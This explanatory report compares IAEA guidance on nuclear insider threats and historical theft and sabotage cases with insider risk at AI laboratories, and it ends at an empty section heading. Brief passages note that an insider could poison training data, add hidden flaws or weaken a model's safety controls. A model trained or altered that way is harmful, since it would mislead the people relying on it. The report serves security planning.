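# IAEA guidance on insider threats at nuclear facilities, and its use as a template for AI laboratories

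## What the IAEA guide says and whom it counts as an insider

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organization that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Since 2006 it has also published the Nuclear Security Series, which gives guidance on protecting nuclear material and nuclear plants from theft and sabotage. One guide in the series deals with insiders, meaning employees, contractors and others whose work gives them authorized access to a plant, its computer systems or its confidential files. Insiders had a part in nearly every documented case of nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known, according to *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), a paper from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

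Companies that develop advanced AI models face a similar problem. Their staff need access to valuable models and code to work on them, and an employee could steal some of that material. Nuclear operators have worked under guidance on insider threats for years, so their rules are an obvious place to look for a template. How well those rules fit depends on what a laboratory has to protect and who can reach it, and the IAEA's definitions are a useful starting point for both questions.

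The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) repeats the principle that responsibility for nuclear security within a State rests entirely with that State. The IAEA does not guard plants itself. The State acts through a competent authority, typically a nuclear regulator, which sets requirements and grants licences. The operator is the person or organization with permission to run a facility, or to use, store or transport nuclear material. The operator has to hire staff, watch them and deny them access if necessary.

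### The guide and its standing

The IAEA's insider guide, *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, came out in January 2020 as No. 8-G (Rev. 1) of the series and replaced the first edition, No. 8, from 2008. It is 37 pages long and applies to every type of nuclear facility, from research reactors to enrichment plants, at every stage from design to decommissioning. Two higher tiers of the series, the Fundamentals and the Recommendations, set out what a State's nuclear security should achieve and which measures it should take. Implementing Guides such as this one describe how to carry out those measures.

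The guide does not bind States, but they may use it to help meet their treaty obligations. The IAEA uses the word "should" to indicate international consensus that a measure, or an equivalent one, is needed. A national regulator can still make such advice enforceable within its own country. For instance, the IAEA recommends that an operator applying for a licence submit a security plan that covers insider threats.

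Experts from member states help draft each publication in the IAEA series, all member states have 120 days to comment, and a committee of their representatives approves the result. The guide is therefore a fair record of what practitioners in many countries regard as good practice. It offers little evidence that the practices work, because its examples are hypothetical and all seventeen entries in its reference list are other publications in the same series. An AI company could still benefit from adopting this agreed judgment, but it would need to look elsewhere for proof that the practices work.

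### What changed between 2008 and 2020

In the IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2008), the word "insider" applied only to adversaries. They had permission to enter a nuclear plant, to take part in moving nuclear material or to see sensitive information, and a loyal technician with the same permission did not count as an insider. In 2020 the agency widened the definition to anyone with authorized access who could cause harm, and kept a separate term, "insider adversary", for someone who knowingly does harm. An operator who follows the newer definition starts by counting everyone who could cause harm instead of looking for bad people.

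The revision also introduced the unwitting insider, whom an adversary tricks into helping, and dropped a distinction between rational and irrational violent insiders. It added checks on applicants' documents, a fitness-for-duty program to deal with staff whose health or habits may impair them, and steps for the day someone leaves, such as canceling computer access and changing passwords.

The largest addition concerns computers. In 2008 the IAEA said little about them beyond a reminder to pay special attention to electronic information. By 2020 it counted remote network access as a form of insider access and included passages on prevention, detection, delay and response for computer systems. An AI laboratory would turn to these passages first, but they are short, and the detail is in the agency's separate publications on computer security and information security.

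There appears to be no newer insider guide from 2025 or 2026. A July 2025 copy of the IAEA's list of series titles still shows the 2020 edition, and the IAEA's report on the year to June 2025 does not mention a successor. The report lists a research project with almost the same title as the guide, several training courses on insider threats, and work on revising the four documents at the top of the series, including the 2011 recommendations on physical protection, which are one level above the insider guide. NTI calls the recommendations' treatment of insiders limited and wants the new text to recommend insider threat programs, with regular reviews, at the level of the State, the facility or both.

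The IAEA is also revising its guide on information security. It sent a draft, *Information Security for Nuclear Security* (2024), to member states for comment, and a later draft (IAEA, 2025) has a section on mitigating insider threats. Since most of what AI laboratories protect is information, the revised guide may matter more to them than a new edition of the insider guide would.

### Who counts as an insider

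The IAEA now defines an insider as an individual with authorized access to nuclear material, to associated facilities or activities, or to sensitive information, "who could commit, or facilitate" a criminal or intentional unauthorized act against nuclear security. The IAEA would class a burglar with a stolen badge as an external adversary, because the burglar's access is not authorized. The word "could" means that the definition depends on what people are able to do, so calling someone an insider does not accuse them of wrongdoing.

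An insider gets this capacity from some mixture of access, authority and knowledge. Access means physical or network entry to the areas, equipment and information that the job requires. Authority is the right to carry out operations and perhaps to give orders to other employees. Knowledge ranges from a rough idea of the site to an expert understanding of its alarms, its safety systems, and its material accounting and control (the records and measurements that show what nuclear material the site holds and where).

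One of the three attributes can be enough to make someone an insider. The IAEA's example is a manager at company headquarters who has little access to the plant but has the authority to issue a counterfeit delivery order sending material to an outside location. Other people, doing their jobs properly, would then move the material. In 2008 the IAEA treated the same manager as a borderline case, a person without access whom an operator could instead cover in its analysis of outsiders. The main definition now includes the manager, which is sensible because fences and guards don't protect against a counterfeit order that looks valid.

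Insiders also have more time than outsiders. An outsider has to get in, act and get out before guards arrive, whereas an insider can choose the weakest target and the best moment, or tamper with a sensor one month and come back in another. The IAEA warns in particular of protracted theft, in which an insider repeatedly takes small amounts so that no one notices a loss, as opposed to abrupt theft, in which the insider takes the whole quantity at once.

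The IAEA lists money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion as motives, alone or in combination. Some people decide by themselves to act maliciously, and the IAEA mentions mental health problems as one possible reason. Others are recruited or blackmailed. An insider may hold any position, from the highest to the lowest, and may work for another organization. Vendors, firefighters and the regulator's inspectors all count as insiders if they have periodic authorized access.

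### Four categories, and the fear of being identified

The IAEA sorts insiders by what they know and how far they will go.

- An unwitting insider has no wish to do harm and no idea of taking part in it. A typical case is the employee who clicks a malicious link in an email that seems to come from a trusted source.
- A passive insider adversary supplies information to another adversary and does nothing else.
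- An active, non-violent insider adversary works by stealth or deceit. This person may steal material, ignore an alarm or open a door for others.
- An active, violent insider adversary does the same things and is also willing to use force against people.

An insider can move between categories, since a non-violent adversary may turn violent under pressure. The categories are mainly used in planning, where an operator can test its defences by pairing each type of insider with each target and asking what would happen.

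The IAEA assumes that an active, non-violent insider might risk detection but would probably not risk identification. It gives no reason at that point, but later paragraphs suggest one. A stock check may reveal a theft, but dozens of people may have had good reason to be in the room, and the thief may have taken the material in several steps, weeks apart. The IAEA notes that unless the operator catches the culprit in the act, it may be hard to pick them out later from the other insiders. An insider adversary can exploit this by committing one small act and waiting to see whether anyone reacts.

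An insider who steals keeps the job, the badge and the chance to try again until identified. The IAEA even counts a non-violent insider adversary as neutralized at the moment of identification. An alarm that can be traced to a person is therefore much more useful than one that shows only that something happened, which is a strong argument for giving each person their own badge and computer account.

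The IAEA offers no data for the assumption, which fits a person who means to stay in the job better than someone who plans to steal once and then flee abroad. That second plan is easier when the theft is a copied file, because identifying the thief does not bring the copy back.

### What there is to protect

A nuclear site must protect its nuclear material, chiefly certain forms of uranium and plutonium. International rules divide this material into Categories I to III according to its attractiveness and the harm it could do in a nuclear explosive device, with Category I the highest. Quantity also matters, so someone who gathers enough lower-category material from several places may end up with the equivalent of a higher category. The site must also protect vital equipment, meaning the components and systems whose sabotage could lead to an unacceptable release of radiation. The IAEA warns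 that an insider adversary may first target the systems that protect the material and equipment, such as cameras and radiation detectors at the exits. Sensitive information can also be a target for theft.

An AI laboratory instead has model weights, source code and algorithmic secrets to protect. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model, given suitable computers, without repeating the expensive training. Source code is the human-readable text of the programs the laboratory uses to train, test and operate its models. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building models, such as a way to get the same performance from less computing power. They may be written in code or in a document, but a researcher can also remember them.

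Model weights are the laboratory asset most like nuclear material, because they are definite objects kept in known places and the laboratory can list the copies. Code is harder to confine because programmers read and change it all day. Employees also take ideas home in their heads every evening, which a detector at the door can't pick up.

Even for weights, the comparison with nuclear material is imperfect, because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place. An inventory check can reveal that plutonium is missing, but it can't detect a copied file. Police may also recover stolen plutonium, whereas nobody can be sure of having recovered every copy of a file.

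Sabotage also has a counterpart at AI laboratories, where an insider adversary with the right permissions could corrupt training data or quietly weaken a model's safety controls. The harm comes from changing something that stays on site, as when someone tampers with a reactor's valves.

The first edition of the IAEA guide, published in 2008, told operators to identify their targets without considering how hard they would be to protect, and then to rank them by the severity of the consequences. This method is worth keeping. A laboratory that followed it would list algorithmic secrets as targets from the start, and only afterwards deal with the problem that it cannot lock them up.

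### Preventive and protective measures

The IAEA divides its measures into preventive and protective, according to when they act. Preventive measures reduce the number of potential insider adversaries or their opportunities. Protective measures detect, delay or respond to a malicious act once it has begun, or limit its consequences. Some measures do both, such as an access log, which helps an investigator afterwards and may also deter someone who knows it exists. A figure in the guide arranges the measures as a sequence of five steps.

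1. Before granting access, the operator looks for behavior or characteristics that may point to a motive, and turns some applicants away.
2. After granting access, the operator keeps looking, because circumstances change.
3. For those who remain, the operator limits access, authority and knowledge, so that fewer people have the opportunity to do serious harm.
4. If someone starts a malicious act anyway, staff and equipment detect it, delay it and respond to it.
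5. If the act succeeds, the operator limits the damage and, where material has gone, tries to locate or recover it.

In the earlier version of this figure, the IAEA drew the people as well as the steps: applicants for access, individuals with access, trusted individuals with opportunity, insiders who begin an act, and insiders who complete one. Each step is meant to stop some people from reaching the next box. The third step matters so much because screening relies on guesses about motive, which can be wrong, while a person who lacks the means can do little harm whatever their motive.

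The IAEA also acknowledges that preventive measures are difficult to evaluate in numbers. An operator cannot count the thefts that background checks prevented, for example. But according to the IAEA, the likelihood of detection and the speed of a response are often measurable.

Under the graded approach, the choice and strictness of measures depend on the current threat, the nature and attractiveness of the material, and the consequences of losing it. A worker with access to Category III material faces lighter checks than one with access to Category I. The principle applies easily to AI, where the weights of a company's most capable model call for stricter rules than those of an old model that anybody can download. AI laboratories have no agreed table of categories like the nuclear field's, so each company would have to define its own.

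Defence in depth is the rule that an insider adversary should have to defeat several layers of measures. These can be technical, such as locks and software controls, or administrative, such as procedures and confidentiality rules. A row of similar barriers may be enough against outsiders, because each one delays them. But an insider's badge opens some of them immediately, and a second locked door adds no protection if the same badge opens both. The IAEA therefore asks for detection measures that are diverse as well as numerous.

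### The definition tried on three people

A contract electrician who spends two weeks at a nuclear plant during a maintenance shutdown is an insider, even though another company pays the wages, because the IAEA explicitly includes contractors. The electrician has narrow access and almost no authority, but their knowledge could be dangerous if the job includes wiring cameras or alarms. If nobody has assessed the electrician's trustworthiness, the IAEA recommends an escort who knows what the work should look like. The escort reduces the electrician's opportunity to do harm, but the electrician is still an insider. The timing also matters because, as the IAEA observed in 2008, maintenance work can greatly increase the number of people with access.

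A network administrator who works from home is also an insider, and probably a more dangerous one than someone with only physical access. The 2008 wording covered such a person only loosely, through access to sensitive information. The IAEA now explicitly includes remote access, advises operators not to allow it for critical systems such as those relevant to safety, and lists network administrators among the staff who need more frequent and thorough checks than, for example, human resources staff. It reasons that someone with high-level privileges might compromise several physically separate assets remotely and at the same time. Delay is useful against someone who has to break through a physical barrier but may fail against someone with valid credentials, so for computer systems the IAEA emphasizes prevention, detection and response. This description would apply almost unchanged to an administrator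 at an AI laboratory.

The third person is an AI researcher who can read her company's whole codebase. Taken literally, the definition leaves her out, because it concerns acts against nuclear security. If weights, code and algorithmic secrets replace nuclear material in the definition, she is plainly an insider for source code. She is also an insider for algorithmic secrets, but the nuclear scheme fits them less well. A plant worker's knowledge is mostly a means of getting at the material, whereas hers is itself what a thief would want. She acquires it by doing her job, so there is no unauthorized act to detect until she passes it on. Her status for the weights depends on how her employer has set up its systems. Permission to read the program that loads a model need not include permission to copy the model. If the company keeps the two separate, she may have expert knowledge of the weights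 but no direct access to them.

Most of a laboratory's technical staff would count as insiders, so the laboratory learns more by asking which of the three things each person can reach and whether their work requires it.

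## Insider theft and sabotage at nuclear sites

The examples in the IAEA guide are hypothetical, so evidence of how its measures fail has to come from real thefts and attacks. As of 2020, fewer than ten detailed case studies of insider events at nuclear facilities were public. *Insider Threats* (Hobbs and Moran, 2015) describes five nuclear cases for people who teach nuclear security, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Insider Threat Case Studies at Radiological and Nuclear Facilities* covers seven.

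### Uranium from the Luch institute, 1992

Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch Scientific Production Association, a state nuclear research institute in Podolsk, south of Moscow, weighed highly enriched uranium, kept the accounts for it and handed it out to research teams. In 1992 he stole about 1.5 kg of it, enriched to 90 percent (Potter and Sokova, 2002). Uranium of that grade is suitable for a weapon, though a bomb would need several times as much.

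Smirnov described his method in Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, a 1996 television interview whose title gives him a different first name. When his colleagues went out to smoke, he tipped some uranium into a small glass sample vial. He wiped the vial, checked it with a Geiger counter, wrapped it in paper and carried it out in his bag. At home he emptied it into a jar on the balcony, and the next day he took the vial back and threw it out with the laboratory's waste. Hobbs and Moran estimate that he did this 25 to 30 times. Investigators put the total stolen at 1,538 grams.

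His motive was money. Prices were rising far faster than his salary, and a newspaper article about someone else's theft of 1,200 grams gave him the idea. He hoped to get about $500, two years' pay, to replace an old refrigerator and a gas stove, but he had no buyer. Camp, in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, thinks it unlikely that this respected veteran would have stolen anything without the economic collapse that followed the end of the Soviet Union. If so, no background check at the time of hiring could have identified him as a risk.

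The laboratory wrote off up to 3 percent of its material as unavoidable loss, and Smirnov kept his thefts below that limit. He could work alone with the uranium, and he also kept the records that should have exposed him. The exits had no radiation detectors, and nobody searched bags. In *Atomic Theft and Atomic Security* (1995), Mytsykov, an aide to Russia's General Prosecutor, blamed gaps in the accounting and lenient guards. He reported that a 1994 review still found poor accounting at one of Luch's storage sites.

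Luch never noticed the loss. Police arrested Smirnov at Podolsk railway station on 9 October 1992, the date given in The Christian Science Monitor's *Trafficking of nuclear material*. Smirnov said he was standing with drunk neighbors whom the police suspected of stealing batteries. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* reports instead that the police suspected Smirnov of taking equipment from Luch. In both accounts, the police were not looking for uranium. He told the officers what was in his lead-wrapped containers because he feared they would open them. The court gave him three years' probation.

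### Extortion at Wilmington, 1979

David Learned Dale was a temporary contractor in a laboratory at General Electric's plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, which made reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium. He worked the day shift on Friday 26 January 1979 and returned at 10:50 p.m., according to *Attempted Extortion* (1979), a circular from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Only permanent staff could enter at that hour. Hobbs and Moran report that Dale showed the guard his Florida driving licence, which had the same blue background as a permanent badge and had got him in several times before. A gate was missing because of maintenance, so he could park beside the laboratory. A faulty lock let him into the area where the plant kept its uranium. He wheeled out two five-gallon cans on a cart and drove off just before midnight, after which he would have had to sign out. According to messages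 in Nuclear Regulatory Commission files, he stole 66 kg of uranium enriched to 2.6 percent.

On Monday the plant manager found a letter and a vial of uranium powder under his office door. The writer wanted $100,000 and threatened to scatter the contents of one can in a major city if the company called the authorities. The company called them anyway. The FBI compared the handwriting with notes that employees had sent to management, arrested Dale on 1 February and recovered the cans from a field three miles away. He had acted for money, and his brother said he was depressed because the job was about to end. A court sentenced him to fifteen years in prison.

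Accounts differ on how the theft came to light. According to Hobbs and Moran, the manager read the letter and then confirmed that the cans were missing. Hendry (1980), in *Safeguards System Response in an Actual Uranium Diversion Incident*, maintains that the plant's system had already detected the loss and that an internal investigation had begun. Hendry worked for General Electric and had a reason to defend the company, but The Texas Observer (1981) also credited a computer tracking system with finding the theft some hours before the demand. Even on that account, the uranium had been gone all weekend, and Dale's handwriting helped the FBI identify him.

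Dale was an insider with a valid badge during the day, but he had no right to be on the site at midnight. He knew from his job where the uranium was and what would get him past the gate. The plant's layered defence of a checkpoint, fences and locked doors failed because one guard did not read a card and two barriers were out of order on the same night.

### Sabotage at Koeberg, San Onofre and Doel

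Rodney Wilkinson worked at the Koeberg nuclear power plant near Cape Town while it was under construction, first as a laborer and later as a safety officer. He opposed apartheid and had deserted the South African army. Near the end of his first stint at the plant, he stole site plans and took them to the African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement, in Zimbabwe. The ANC persuaded him to go back and carry out the attack himself.

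Wilkinson rehearsed by smuggling in bottles of whisky and vodka about the size of a bomb. A guard caught him at least once and let him off with a warning about contraband. He then brought in four limpet mines, one at a time, in a hidden compartment of his car and kept them in his office desk. From there he carried them under his clothes through a second checkpoint. He had to undress and put on protective clothing to enter one area, so he pushed the mine through a plastic air barrier and picked it up on the other side.

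The plant's managers had predicted an ANC attack on 16 December 1982, a public holiday. Wilkinson missed that date and set the fuses the next day, with a 24-hour delay so that the mines would explode when few people were on site. The planners had timed the attack for before the reactors contained nuclear fuel, to avoid a release of radiation. The explosions delayed the plant by eighteen months. Hobbs and Moran put the damage at $50 million, and Camp put it at 500 million rand. A rand was worth nearly a dollar then, so one of the estimates must be badly wrong.

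Wilkinson left the country before anyone caught him, and South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission granted him amnesty in 1999. Koeberg apparently had no vetting and no program for observing staff behavior. Even a modest check might have revealed his desertion. The plant's best chance of catching him came when a guard found the bottles, but the guard saw only a man with a drink and did not ask how it had got so far into the plant.

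Other cases of confirmed or suspected sabotage involved only materials and equipment already on site. At the San Onofre plant in California in 2012, staff found engine coolant in the oil system of an emergency diesel generator, and the company reported evidence of possible tampering. In August 2014, someone drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine of Doel 4, a Belgian reactor. The turbine overheated, and the reactor stayed out of service for months. The Doel case remains unsolved, so the saboteur's position and motive are unknown, but it fits the IAEA's assumption that a non-violent insider tries to avoid identification.

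### Centrifuge designs from Almelo, 1974

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took information from the Netherlands, where he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of URENCO, the European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. In October 1974 his employer lent him to the enrichment plant at Almelo for sixteen days to translate secret documents on a German centrifuge. His clearance did not cover this work, but the project needed a translator, and Hobbs and Moran conclude that the employer deliberately ignored the approval procedure.

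The translators worked in a temporary office outside the plant's security perimeter. It had no toilets or canteen, so they went inside to use the plant's, often without the required escort. The office had only one typist, so they could take notes and even original documents away to finish the work elsewhere. When someone saw Khan making notes in Urdu, he said he was writing a personal letter. A colleague reported him three times for keeping restricted papers at home, but no official investigation followed.

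Suspicion grew only after the Pakistani embassy asked about specialized centrifuge parts. Khan's superiors then moved him away from sensitive work while investigators built a case. The move warned him, and in December 1975 he left for Pakistan, where he used the designs in the country's nuclear weapons program. Of these cases, Almelo is the most similar to theft from an AI laboratory, because Khan had a legitimate reason to read the documents and left the originals in their files, so no inventory would have shown a loss. The colleague's reports could have stopped him if anyone had acted on them.

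### Ten assumptions that failed

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by Matthew Bunn of Harvard and Scott Sagan of Stanford, collects mistakes, whereas security guides usually collect good practices. It lists ten lessons, most of them warnings against an assumption that managers make, and illustrates each with at least one case.

| Assumption | A case against it |
|---|---|
| Serious insider problems do not happen in my organization. | Two Sikh bodyguards killed the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984. She had refused to move Sikh guards to the outer perimeter. |
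| Background checks solve the problem. | Thieves took £26 million from a Northern Irish bank in 2004 after kidnapping the families of two managers. |
| Someone will act on obvious warning signs. | Major Nidal Hasan of the US Army defended suicide bombers openly for years before he killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009. |
| Insiders do not conspire. | A group at a Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in 1998. |
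| One strong measure is enough. | Researchers defeated all 120 types of tamper-indicating seal that they tested, in about five minutes on average. |
| Culture and discontent do not matter. | Guards at the Y-12 weapons site in Tennessee, tired of false alarms, let three protesters reach a uranium store in 2012. |
| Insiders do not know how to get around the defences. | Robert Hanssen, who spied on the FBI from within, searched its database for his own name. |
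| Staff follow the security rules. | Managers at Y-12 told guards the targets of mock attacks up to three weeks in advance. |
| Only deliberate malice matters. | The army scientist Bruce Ivins apparently posted the anthrax letters of 2001 to revive interest in the threat. Five people died. |
| Prevention is enough. | The emergency plan for the Fukushima Daiichi plant called a severe accident practically unthinkable. |

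Few of these cases are nuclear thefts or sabotage. The Y-12 protesters were outsiders and Fukushima was an accident. Bunn and Sagan borrow from other fields because they think the same habits, such as putting production first or trusting a loyal group too much, occur in most organizations. That is plausible, and the Almelo case supports it, but the guide gives examples of these mistakes and does not measure how common they are.

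Some cases can also be interpreted in more than one way. Gandhi's officials wanted to move her Sikh guards because of their religion. She objected on principle, and most of the guards presumably posed no threat to her. A company that restricted all employees of one nationality would face the same objection and might lose the cooperation of the people most likely to notice a problem.

The guide includes a nuclear example of ignored warnings. Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and was allowed in without an escort, except in the vital areas. He called non-Muslim coworkers infidels and told union colleagues to look out if a holy war came. The rules required them to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none did. Yemen arrested him in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda. He is not known to have harmed any of the plants, so the case does not show what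 a report would have prevented.

Bunn and Sagan cite figures from studies of other crimes. In one database of thefts from guarded non-nuclear facilities, guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts. In a study of computer sabotage by insiders, 97 percent of the saboteurs had caused concern among supervisors or coworkers beforehand, and 92 percent of the attacks followed a setback at work such as a dismissal or a dispute. These last two figures don't show how likely a troubled or aggrieved employee is to commit sabotage, because the researchers studied only known saboteurs and did not count the many employees who lose a promotion, complain about it and do no harm.

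In the guide, Bunn and Sagan also criticized the IAEA for building malice into its 2008 definition of an insider, which could lead operators to overlook people like Ivins or staff who are merely careless. The wider definition that the IAEA adopted in 2020 addresses much of this criticism. Edwards, Scott and Rodger (2018), in *Insider Threat*, a paper from the UK's National Nuclear Laboratory, share Bunn and Sagan's worry about relying too much on vetting and rules. Bunn and Sagan reissued their guide as a book chapter in 2017, then updated it for a training course in 2018 as *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*, adding a warning about rapid radicalization.

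### Do insiders commit nearly all nuclear thefts?

Insiders committed or assisted "virtually all the cases of nuclear theft in which the circumstances are known", according to the introduction to a 2017 book by Bunn and Sagan. The claim appears in much of this literature. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (2025), by Baweja, Barr and Murphy of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, repeats it without making a new count.

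The wording of this claim has varied. A US government fact sheet, *Insider Threat to Nuclear and Radiological Materials* (2012), refers to "almost all known cases". Bunn and Sagan wrote "all of the cases" in 2014, again limiting the claim to cases whose circumstances are known. Hobbs and Moran also refer to all cases, but only those involving highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither the 2014 guide nor the 2025 report lists the cases behind the claim, so readers cannot check it directly.

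In the former Soviet Union, where many of the known cases occurred, insiders committed six of the seven known thefts or attempted diversions of weapons-usable material between 1992 and 1998. That is consistent with "virtually all", and with "all" if an insider helped with the seventh. But seven is a small number, and other counts differ. Bellona, an environmental group, cites one expert who counted twelve significant diversions from 1992 to 1995 and another who counted some twenty Russian criminal cases involving radioactive material. Mytsykov counted about ten criminal cases over four years. The total depends on which materials are included and whether one counts diversions or prosecutions.

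The words "circumstances are known" exclude many cases, because a seizure can prove that material left a site without showing who took it. In 2011 a smuggler's sample of highly enriched uranium turned up in Moldova. The Center for Public Integrity (2015) reported that it was the third such sample to pass through the capital in just over a decade, and that all three seemed to come from the same restricted military site in Russia. Mytsykov describes an unemployed man who tried to sell 5.1 kg of uranium-238, which is not itself suitable for a bomb. Investigators traced it to the weapons institute at Arzamas-16 but never established who had removed it, or when.

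The American record also has gaps. Uranium went missing from a plant at Apollo, Pennsylvania, in the 1960s, and Gilinsky argues in *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored* that Israel took it. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission document cites a 1978 report which found that the public record on other possible US thefts remained unclear.

Bunn and Sagan see "every reason to believe" that insiders were responsible for the unexplained cases, in which someone took bulk material without anybody noticing. This inference is reasonable for a well-guarded site but weaker for some Russian sites of the 1990s. At one shipyard, Mytsykov found nuclear material in a building with no alarm, no guard and inadequate locks, which an outsider could have entered.

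Insiders could also account for a high share of thefts even if very few employees were dishonest. If fences and guards stop nearly all outsiders, the few thefts that succeed will be inside jobs. An AI company therefore cannot use the nuclear figure to estimate its own insider risk, particularly if outsiders can attack its computers from another country.

### How far the cases can guide a choice of measures

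A well-documented case can show how a security measure fails, but not how often it works. After Wilmington, a plant manager knows to test whether guards read badges or only glance at the color. But there is no record of employees who decide not to steal because of a detector, or of thieves who go unnoticed, as Smirnov would have if he had caught an earlier train.

Poor records can hide a theft even after an arrest. Mytsykov describes a storekeeper at the weapons center Chelyabinsk-70 who stole 5.5 kg of uranium-238 together with platinum, titanium and tantalum. Investigators could not establish a shortage because the store had not taken an inventory. Other cases are kept secret, and Bunn and Sagan admit that they have probably missed some serious ones. They describe empirical research on nuclear security as in its infancy. Baweja and colleagues note that software for detecting insiders is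 hard to test with so few known incidents. Much of the detail on Smirnov and Wilkinson comes from the men themselves, who may have misremembered or embellished their stories.

Security measures do occasionally catch insiders. On 24 March 2009 Alex Maestas, a technician at Los Alamos National Laboratory, tried to leave his work area with about $2,000 worth of gold solder contaminated with plutonium. He had first tested it on a monitor that detects only alpha radiation, which the gold probably blocked, and no alarm sounded. A different monitor on his way out, which also detected beta radiation, caught him.

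## Insider risk at AI laboratories

Frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. The best-documented insider cases at these companies and their rivals are a conviction, a civil suit and a pending prosecution. None is reported to have involved stolen model weights. Laboratories have other things worth taking, and different staff have access to each of them.

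### What an insider could take or alter

| Asset | Staff who need it | What an insider adversary could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Engineers who run the training and serving systems, and some researchers who study a model's internals | Copy the files, or swap in an altered version |
| Source code | Most programmers and researchers, though few need all of it | Copy it, or add a hidden flaw |
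| Algorithmic secrets | Researchers and the people who plan training runs | Pass them on in a document or a conversation |
| Training data | Data engineers, researchers, and contractors who write or grade examples | Copy it, or plant examples that teach the model bad behavior |
| Unrestricted internal models | Safety testers and researchers who measure what a model can do | Get help that the public version would refuse |

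Before releasing a model, a laboratory usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests and adds filters around it. Some staff need a version without these restrictions to measure how much the model could help someone planning a cyberattack. They type questions and read the answers without handling the weights. An insider adversary with this access could misuse the model without removing any files, so a system that looks only for theft would miss the misuse.

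Weights are the easiest asset to restrict by job. Many researchers can run experiments through a program that loads the model for them, so only a small group has to handle the files. Code and methods spread much further because people build on each other's work. Some staff don't need any of these assets but see them anyway. OpenAI tells employees to wipe their whiteboards in case someone has recruited the kitchen or cleaning staff, according to an October 2026 report in Mint. The IAEA would count those workers as insiders if they have authorized access to the rooms.

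### Linwei Ding's year of uploads

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 and gave him access to confidential information about the supercomputers it uses to train AI models. He uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files covered Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, and a custom networking card.

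Published counts of the files differ because the charges grew. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* explains that the figure of more than 500 files is the earlier one. A later indictment raised it to more than 1,000 unique files. The evidence at trial came to more than 2,000 pages.

Ding used routine credentials and approved tools such as cloud storage, according to *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (2026), an article on the trial by the law firm BakerHostetler. Prosecutors indicated that Google detected unusual activity and reported it, but he had been able to upload files for almost a year. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company, he downloaded the material to his own computer. This is close to what the IAEA calls protracted theft, except that copying the files did not deplete any stock.

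Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports their allegation that an intern used Ding's identification card several times while Ding was in China, to make it appear that he was at the office. Badge records help investigators only if employees use their own badges. The intern presumably knew that something was odd, as Khan's colleague did at Almelo, but there is no public sign that the intern reported it.

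On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned all seven espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, during the period of the uploads, that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The seven trade-secret convictions remain. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than twelve months in prison, two years of supervised release, a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The standard range was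 zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

Ding is appealing, according to MLex (*Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Some later news stories describe him as convicted of stealing for China, which is no longer accurate.

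### xAI's claims against Xuechen Li

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. It alleges that he downloaded confidential material about its chatbot, Grok, and a September 2025 opinion column, SC Media's *What the recent xAI case taught us about insider risk*, mentions reports that he deleted logs to cover his tracks. Li denies wrongdoing. The claims are civil, and his case was still open in June 2026.

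xAI also sued OpenAI, which had tried to recruit him. The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed that suit in February 2026 but let xAI amend it, then dismissed it for good on 15 June, as Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* describes. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that its engineers knew he might have. OpenAI maintains that Li never worked there, although Mint described him months later as an engineer who went to OpenAI.

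The amended complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to CNA's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, xAI argued that OpenAI wanted methods he understood, especially for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Lin replied that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work and that nobody could infer a request for secrets from such questions.

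The two suits concern two ways knowledge leaves a laboratory, through downloads and through job interviews. Downloads leave traces that an employer can search for, unless someone deletes them, but a job interview takes place outside the building and leaves no record on the old employer's computers. Nuclear operators rarely face leaks that happen only through conversation. An AI company can ask staff to sign confidentiality agreements, but after the ruling it may struggle to prove that a rival tried to get someone to break one.

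### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

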